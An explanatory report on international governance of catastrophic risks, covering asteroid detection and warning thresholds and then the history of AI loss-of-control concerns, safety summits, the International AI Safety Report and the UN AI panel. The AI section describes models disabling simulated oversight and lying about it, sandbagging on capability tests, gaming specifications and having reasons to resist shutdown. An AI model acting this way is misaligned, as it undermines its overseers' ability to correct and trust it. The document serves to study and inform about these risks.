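The Gubbio clay held roughly 80 micrograms of iridium per square metre, which comes to about 41,000 tonnes worldwide. Meteorites contain about half a gram per tonne, so that much iridium would have come from some 80 billion tonnes of asteroid. Alvarez and colleagues assumed that only about a fifth of the material had spread around the world, which implied an asteroid about 7 kilometres wide. Combining several methods, they settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4. They argued that dust from the impact had darkened the sky for years and stopped plants from growing. Brian Toon and others modelled this dust shortly before they worked on nuclear winter.

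The paper explained an ancient extinction, but asteroids still cross the Earth's orbit. *Dealing with the impact hazard* (Morrison, 2002) explains that scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit by counting craters on the Moon or the asteroids themselves. A 10-kilometre asteroid hits about once in 100 million years, and smaller ones hit more often. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* compares the average yearly death toll from impacts with that from airliner crashes or floods. For example, an impact that killed 1.5 billion people once every 500,000 years would average 3,000 deaths a year, although almost every year would have none.

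### From a workshop to a search target

NASA held a workshop on asteroid impacts at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. The participants estimated how often impacts occur and how large one must be to cause a global disaster, but nobody published the proceedings. Congress took an interest only after astronomers discovered that an asteroid had passed close to the Earth in March 1989. At the request of the House of Representatives, NASA convened a group under the astronomer David Morrison, which published the *Spaceguard Survey* in January 1992. The report proposed six new telescopes that would find most asteroids wider than 1 kilometre within 25 years. They would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and the government did not build them.

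In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. That same week, a House committee called for NASA to catalogue the large asteroids and comets within ten years. In 1998, NASA adopted a target of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre within a decade. By then, electronic cameras on existing telescopes could do much of the work for which Morrison's group had wanted new telescopes.

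The search met its target about three years late. In 2011 NASA estimated that astronomers had found over 90 per cent of roughly 1,000 such asteroids, and none of those found was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The search had therefore ruled out most of the danger implied by the 1980 paper. Progress on smaller asteroids was slower. In 2005 Congress asked for 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres to be found by 2020, but by that year astronomers had found about 40 per cent.

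### What came before Chelyabinsk

The 2001 white paper *The Comet/Asteroid Impact Hazard* pointed out that no formal links existed between the astronomers who would discover a threat and the agencies that might deflect it. That year the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up an Action Team on the problem. The team gained a practical example in December 2004, when the calculated chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in 2029 reached almost 3 per cent (*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). Apophis was then thought to be about 375 metres wide. Further observations ruled out the 2029 impact.

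The team's draft recommendations of 15 December 2011, *Near-Earth objects, 2011-2012* (United Nations, 2011), proposed a warning network and a group of space agencies to plan missions. On 15 February 2013, while the responsible UN subcommittee was meeting in Vienna, an asteroid nearly 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. It had approached from the direction of the Sun, and nobody had detected it beforehand. The blast injured more than 1,500 people and damaged over 7,200 buildings.

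On 11 December 2013 the General Assembly welcomed the recommendations, and both bodies started work in 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories, orbit analysts and space institutions, and NASA coordinates it. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of space agencies, and the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs it. The Chelyabinsk meteor drew attention to the risk and may have hastened approval, but the design for the two bodies was already 14 months old.

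### The thresholds

The two bodies then agreed on thresholds, the measured values at which each must warn or act. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) lists them. An asteroid must meet every condition in a given row.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
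| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

The chairs of the two bodies described the 1 per cent threshold as a compromise between alarmism and warning too late. Warnings start at 10 metres because most objects wider than that can have effects that reach the ground. The damage at Chelyabinsk surprised experts and led them to put the lower limit for ground preparations at 20 metres. When the probability of impact is above 10 per cent, analysts can also draw a risk corridor, the strip of the Earth's surface along which the asteroid might fall.

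### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The first asteroid to meet the warning threshold was 2024 YR4, in January 2025. Its possible impact date was 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), written for NASA, reconstructs the case from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. The probabilities below are NASA's.

| Date | Chance of impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% at first | A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid |
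| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | Orbit centres at NASA, at ESA and in Italy agree that it has crossed the threshold |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA's planetary defence office notifies its own leaders and other American agencies |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs |
| 30 January | 1.3% | The UN office notifies member states |
| 5 February | About 1.9% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
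| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations move the likely path away from the Earth |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN and NASA send closing notices |

The warning reached governments within three days of the three centres agreeing. Mission planning was less automatic. SMPAG had intended crossing a threshold to trigger specific actions, and the asteroid was probably large enough to qualify, but the group's members chose to wait until it faded from view in April or May. Borzych explains that they treated the thresholds as guidance. NASA expected the delay to do little harm.

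Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew the asteroid's size. Astronomers usually estimate an asteroid's diameter from its brightness and its albedo, the share of sunlight that it reflects:

diameter in km = 1,329 ÷ √albedo × 10^(−H/5)

H is the asteroid's standard brightness, about 23.9 for 2024 YR4. An albedo of 0.15 gives a diameter of 57 metres and one of 0.4 gives 35 metres, so an asteroid of this brightness could be above or below SMPAG's size limit. In late March, after the danger had passed, the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's heat and narrowed its size to 60 metres, give or take 7.

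Waiting might have mattered if the asteroid had stayed dangerous. NASA engineers later calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached it in February 2027. A decision in May would have left about seven months to prepare, and the engineer who led the analysis said nobody can currently get such a mission ready that fast.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

The first observations of an asteroid cover only a few days of its orbit, and a small error in its speed grows over the years. Analysts therefore calculate a long, thin band of positions where it could be on the day. If every position in the band is equally likely and the Earth is inside it, then

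chance of impact = width of the Earth ÷ length of the band

The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. Each new observation shortens the band:

| Length of the band | Is the Earth inside? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2,540,000 km | Yes | 0.5% |
| 1,270,000 km | Yes | 1% |
| 420,000 km | Yes | 3% |
| 200,000 km | No | 0% |

The chance of impact rises as the band shortens, because the Earth takes up more of it, and drops once the band no longer includes the Earth. In practice the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the band than near the ends, so the chance drops less abruptly. If the asteroid were on course to hit, the band would shrink around the Earth and the chance would climb towards 100 per cent. A 3 per cent chance means this would happen in about three out of 100 such cases.

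In mid-January 2025, Davide Farnocchia, an orbit analyst at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told his colleagues that the impact probability was likely to pass 1 per cent. They therefore expected the rise, but journalists kept asking why the figure changed.

### The Moon

By the time 2024 YR4 faded from view, its most likely position along the band was 269,000 kilometres from the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. The Moon was still within the range of possible positions, and the chance that the asteroid would hit it had risen to 4.3 per cent. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, most astronomers assumed they would have to wait until 2028 to learn more, but one team found two short periods in February 2026 when Webb might detect the asteroid.

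The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February, and the standard error shrank to 720 kilometres. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) calculates that the asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, and rules out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years. NASA (2026) puts the distance from the Moon's surface at 21,200 kilometres and stresses that the asteroid's orbit had not changed.

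The thresholds apply only to impacts on Earth. At a meeting that same month, IAWN (2026) decided that it did not need to issue formal alerts about lunar impacts, although a threat to people on the Moon might justify an alert.

### Why this case was easier

Industry does not cause asteroid impacts, so no company had a product to defend, as DuPont did with CFCs. NASA's search was also cheap, at about $4 million a year for much of the 2000s. Other countries benefited from American telescopes whether or not they paid for any. States that accepted the two bodies agreed to share information and consider advice, but they did not have to give anything up.

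Astronomers can also measure the hazard and soon learn whether a forecast was right. Three centres independently calculate the probability of an impact from shared observations, which makes it hard for any one government to exaggerate or hide a threat. Thresholds like these, which some people also propose for AI capabilities, work best when experts already agree on how to calculate the number they are based on.

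The system still depends on a few people and machines. According to Borzych, the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could probably have measured the asteroid's orbit precisely enough within a week of discovery to prevent the alarm. When wildfires closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January 2025, Farnocchia continued the American calculations from his home in Idaho. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and a NASA space telescope due for launch no earlier than September 2027 should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do, so the same few people may have to judge many more alerts.

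### Who may deflect an asteroid

NASA showed in September 2022 that deflection can work, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. But no treaty establishes who may order such a mission. SMPAG can only recommend one, and a country with suitable rockets could act alone or refuse to act.

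Deflecting an asteroid could also endanger countries it would otherwise have missed, because a push too weak to make it miss the Earth would still move its expected point of impact along the risk corridor. A 1972 convention requires states to pay for damage their space objects cause on the ground, but it is unclear whether this covers an asteroid they have moved. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that a government able to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

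For a large asteroid or a late warning, a nuclear explosion might be the only method powerful enough, but the 1963 test ban prohibits using one. SMPAG (2021) described its study of this option as politically sensitive, and SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) shows that members were still compiling the existing literature on it. Their plan for responding to a credible threat was also still a draft.

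Several spacecraft may visit Apophis around its close but harmless pass in April 2029. SMPAG's lawyers are considering whether one country could claim priority there and who would be responsible if one mission spoiled another's science. IAWN and SMPAG expect to take part in an exercise in Montreal in May 2027. Some members of IAWN's steering committee have suggested basing it on a fictional asteroid with more than a 10 per cent chance of impact, so that emergency services would have to respond too.

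## Artificial intelligence from early conjectures to an international safety report

The warning that people could lose control of intelligent machines began purely as an argument, because no such machine existed to observe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, three founders of computing.

In a lecture in Manchester in 1951, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain how. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in *Science* in 1960 that this could happen if people gave a machine a purpose that differed from what they wanted, and it acted so fast that they noticed too late to stop it. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned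 to beat its author, the engineer Arthur Samuel.

Samuel replied in the same journal that September, arguing that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. But the machine Wiener described could do damage without a will, by carrying out a purpose that people had specified badly.

Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, added a feedback loop in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Whether this happens depends on how long each redesign takes. If each one takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took, then

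total time = time for the first redesign ÷ (1 − r)

If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before (r = 0.5), the whole series fits into four years. If improvements get harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them, each redesign takes at least as long as the last (r is 1 or more) and there is no explosion. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

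### The argument and its early critics

Three later writers developed these remarks into a systematic argument: the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, in *Human Compatible* (2019). In outline, it has four steps:

1. A capable system pursues its goals effectively, sometimes by means its designers did not foresee.
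2. Those goals may differ from what people want. Greater intelligence does not correct the error, because a system can understand what people meant and still pursue something else.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, to keep its goal unchanged and to gain resources, since all of these help it achieve the goal. It therefore has a reason to resist correction.
4. If the system plans and persuades better than people do, they may be unable to correct it.

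Experiments have confirmed that AI systems can pursue unintended goals. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call it specification gaming when a system follows its instructions literally but violates their intention.

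The claim about resisting correction has relied more on mathematics. Suppose a system can reach ten outcomes, and nine of them require it to stay switched on. If a randomly chosen goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a nine in ten chance that it favours one that requires staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this in 2021. But developers do not choose goals at random, so the theorem does not show that a trained system would resist correction. Turner has since warned against reading it that way.

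Many AI researchers were unconvinced. In 2009 their American professional society convened a panel at Asilomar, whose members were mostly sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the worry in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that evolution gave people a drive for dominance, which engineers have no reason to build into a machine. Russell answered that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that from happening even without a survival instinct. His answer works against LeCun's point about evolution but is weaker against critics who doubt that engineers would build a machine that pursues a goal so single-mindedly.

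Russell proposed to remove the robot's incentive by making it uncertain about what people want. In the "off-switch game", which he published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in 2017, a robot considers an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can act, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action:

- value of acting = average of U
- value of switching off = 0
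- value of waiting = average of U, counting every negative value as 0

If U is +10 with a probability of 60 per cent and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore gains by leaving the person in charge. However, a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and if the person makes the wrong choice more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot in this example does better by ignoring them.

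### A field built on private money

Philanthropists paid for most of the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up advanced AI, then decided that it would be dangerous by default and turned to safety. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014.

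In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought these groups together in Puerto Rico with leading researchers from universities and AI companies. Thousands of people then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter came with a list of technical and legal problems, and researchers could support work on them without believing in an intelligence explosion. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, soon became the largest funder. It gave $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's centre at Berkeley and pledged $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

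A second meeting took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, the site of the geneticists' conference of 1975. Its organisers published 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. One principle called for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. The geneticists' rules had more effect because public funders could enforce them through grants, whereas the companies developing AI in 2017 mostly used their own money.

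Surveys tested whether people outside this circle shared the concern. Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at major machine-learning conferences how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. They also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Share who replied | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even odds of machines doing every task better |
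|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

The surveys show that concern was common among ordinary researchers, but the figures are uncertain. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116.

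After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the warning reached the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

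The 2023 statement had such varied signatories partly because it was so short. It named no mechanism, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Governments could see from it that many experts were worried, but it contained nothing they could assess, whereas other chemists could check the reactions and rates in Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland's paper on chlorofluorocarbons.

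### Who set the agenda

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, applies the idea of an epistemic community to AI safety. The study examines four ways members recruited one another and produced knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It traces the field's founding ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions today. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting and research reinforced each other, and that members then moved into companies, universities and policy organisations. Peter Haas described much the same route to influence in other fields, but the AI safety community had rich private donors and an unusually specific moral philosophy.

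Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres went further, arguing in 2024 that the movement's ideas descend partly from eugenics and that talk of future catastrophe protects companies from scrutiny of the harm they do now. Just before the first government summit on AI safety in 2023, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the people AI was already affecting and focused on speculative risks.

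Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge, the claim that the public can attend to only one kind of danger, in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments did not measure how officials use their time or how donors use their money, both of which are scarcer than public concern.

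Defenders of the field also point out that the source of a study's funding does not determine whether its findings are true. Cold War budgets paid for the first measurements of rising carbon dioxide, and the measurements were right. But funding does affect which questions people study. In climate science, many laboratories with different sponsors could check the carbon dioxide record. In AI safety, the same few donors supported much of the theory, the forecasting and the training of new researchers, so agreement among the people they funded was weaker evidence than it seemed. Bengio's and Hinton's concern is harder to attribute to this funding, since both built their careers outside AI safety and became concerned late.

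### The first "IPCC for AI"

Governments had tried to create an expert body for AI five years before the extinction statement, for other reasons. In June 2018 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, committed to an international study group, according to CIFAR's *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018). According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), Canada intended it as a counterpart to the IPCC, and both countries saw it as a check on the American free-market approach.

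The Prime Minister of Canada published a broad mandate for the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel would cover science, the economy, human rights, geopolitics and culture, but its suggested themes did not include loss of control. It would also share best practices and coordinate the work of others. It would write assessments "at the request of its members", so unlike the IPCC it had no regular report to produce.

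The two leaders took the plan to the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies at Biarritz in August 2019, and all except the United States supported it. The Americans joined in 2020, partly to shape the body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. They also had it renamed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence because, Brookings reports, the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the partnership that June.

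It set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, as CADE's *Global Partnership on AI launched* lists them. Brookings identifies three problems that followed:

- Control. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work, so other members felt that the partnership belonged to its two founders.
- Money. To attract members, the founders had asked for small or voluntary contributions. Governments also find it nearly impossible to pay another government's centre. Staff came and went, and Brookings estimates that any such body needs $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.
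- Purpose. Experts thought they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that the experts should supply practical tools.

In July 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which already hosted its secretariat. The partnership had grown to 29 members by then, and the combined body has 44.

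Unlike the IPCC, the partnership had no defined product and no treaty negotiators waiting for one. It also left out China, so it could not have given all the leading AI powers a common account of the science. The limit on policy advice cannot have been decisive, because the IPCC does not recommend policies either.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The British government organised the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable general-purpose models, the "frontier" of AI, pose particular dangers. It named misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had argued for decades that AI could pose such dangers before rival governments signed a text acknowledging them.

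Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. These are government offices whose staff test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, under voluntary agreements with AI companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists similar institutes in Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU by early 2025, and quotes the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, according to its mission statement (2024).

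The institutes gave governments technical expertise of their own, which they had lacked in earlier cases. Officials in the 1970s had to rely on outside chemists to judge the danger to the ozone layer. The British institute hired researchers from leading laboratories and could examine models directly, though only with the access that companies chose to give.

### How experts write the international report

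At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a scientific assessment chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. The British government commissioned the series, and its institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

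More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A team of just over 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior scientists, civil society groups, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the panel. The writers used the panel's comments where they thought it appropriate and had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

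This arrangement lies between the IPCC and a purely independent panel. No government can block a sentence, and the report published in February could include evidence from as late as November 2025. But no government has accepted any of the findings as its own. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, which had nominated an adviser for the first edition and has most of the leading AI companies. The series also depends on one government for its staff. According to David Guston and colleagues, boundary organisations stay stable by answering to both science and politics. By that test, the series has a weak link to most of the governments it is meant to inform.

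Where experts differ, the writers describe each position and try to explain the disagreement rather than reach a single agreed view. The text carries a disclaimer that it need not represent the opinion of the chair, any contributor or any government. On loss of control, the writers trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Each chapter on a risk also lists gaps in the evidence. This format avoids the pressure towards a cautious common statement that critics see in the IPCC, but it gives ministers less to act on, because a minister who reads that some experts consider extinction plausible and others consider it implausible still has to decide whom to believe.

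### What the 2026 edition concluded

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. It lists three conditions for this to happen: a system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

They concluded that the systems of the time did not have the capabilities. Agents failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks for renting them. But the writers reported early signs of several of the abilities that would matter:

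- Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.
- Some models got lower scores on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.
- Models regularly recognised that they were being tested, so a good result in a test was weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

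Most of these results come from laboratory settings designed to provoke the behaviour, so they show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use. Even so, they gave the old argument experimental support. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The writers gave no probability of loss of control and said the available evidence was insufficient to determine whether current behaviour would develop into it.

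Their reassurance about existing systems no longer held by September 2026. That month, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from a separate UN scientific panel, found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present in a real incident that summer.

Bengio's team had already recognised that a yearly report would fall behind. In October 2025 it issued the first of two short Key Updates to the 2025 edition, on capabilities. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained in the foreword that important changes can happen within months or even weeks. Bengio introduced the second, on safeguards and risk management, in November. The 2026 edition gives a measure of the problem. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which implies that

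growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3

A figure for agents that was accurate on publication would therefore be too low by a factor of about three when the next edition came out. Over five years, the IPCC's shortest cycle, the same rate of growth would make it too low by a factor of about 380.

The second edition is also narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI systems, partly because the UN panel was expected to cover the wider subjects. The change makes the report more useful on the questions with the least evidence. It also strengthens the complaint that official attention follows the safety community's priorities, although the 2026 edition still has chapters on jobs, fraud and emotional dependence on chatbots.

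### Summits and institutes without "safety"

Governments have continued to hold the summits, but with different aims.

| Date | Place | Name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on frontier risks; mandate for the scientific report |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Plan to link the institutes; 16 companies promise safety frameworks |
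| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries sign a statement on inclusive AI; the United States and Britain decline |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | 86 countries sign a declaration without concrete commitments |

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from safety towards adoption and economic development. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration. It contained only voluntary initiatives, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The day before the declaration's release, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Aletihad (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that leading AI companies also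 made two voluntary commitments at the summit. The broader agenda helped attract more countries, including many that had no frontier companies and were more interested in access to AI than in controlling it.

The institutes also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four months later. Their network did the same in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network's members have since met in Seoul to work on common methods for testing models.

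Governments still test models for danger, despite the new names. The American government rejects international control but has intervened directly at home. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in 2026, at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their abilities in cyberattacks.

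Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after that in 2028.

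## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and the dispute over what should follow it

The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report both depended on one government's invitation. In 2025 the United Nations, where every state has a seat, created its own expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Few governments objected to a scientific review, but they disagree much more about whether it should lead to an international institution with powers over AI and who would control that institution.

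### How the panel came about

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The advisers also discussed an agency that could monitor AI development and verify compliance with rules, but did not recommend one for the time being. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the panel as a direct product of the advisers' work.

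In September 2024, governments committed to both the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, setting up both bodies.

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, they came from more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Guterres proposed a list and the General Assembly appointed the people on it. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs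 the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The panel must publish an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy, and it can issue shorter briefs between reports. Governments chose the members but have no say in the text, unlike in the IPCC.

### The vote on the members

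The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Most American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

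The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had been opaque, as reported in Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*.

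The charge of overreach is weak as an objection to the panel itself, because the panel is not allowed even to recommend policies, let alone regulate. The charge is stronger as a prediction that international rules will follow the panel's work. In 1990 the General Assembly opened talks on a climate treaty within months of the IPCC's first report, so a government that wants no international rules on AI has some reason to resist an assessment that might lead to them.

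Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, might create a conflict of interest. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping the rules. Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

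### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the contents as a "broad consensus" among its members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The disclaimer doesn't specify how many members must agree on a finding, so it only partly answers Britain's request. But the looser standard allows 40 people from fields as different as robotics and children's rights to publish within months.

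The members devoted much of the report to why outsiders find it hard to judge AI systems. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and many older tests are now so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Several leading companies restrict models that cross a risk threshold, but each company sets its own threshold and no outsider is required to verify the result.

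The panel also put figures on how few actors build the technology:

| Share or number in 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private companies produced 91 per cent of those models. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. The governments of most rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up.

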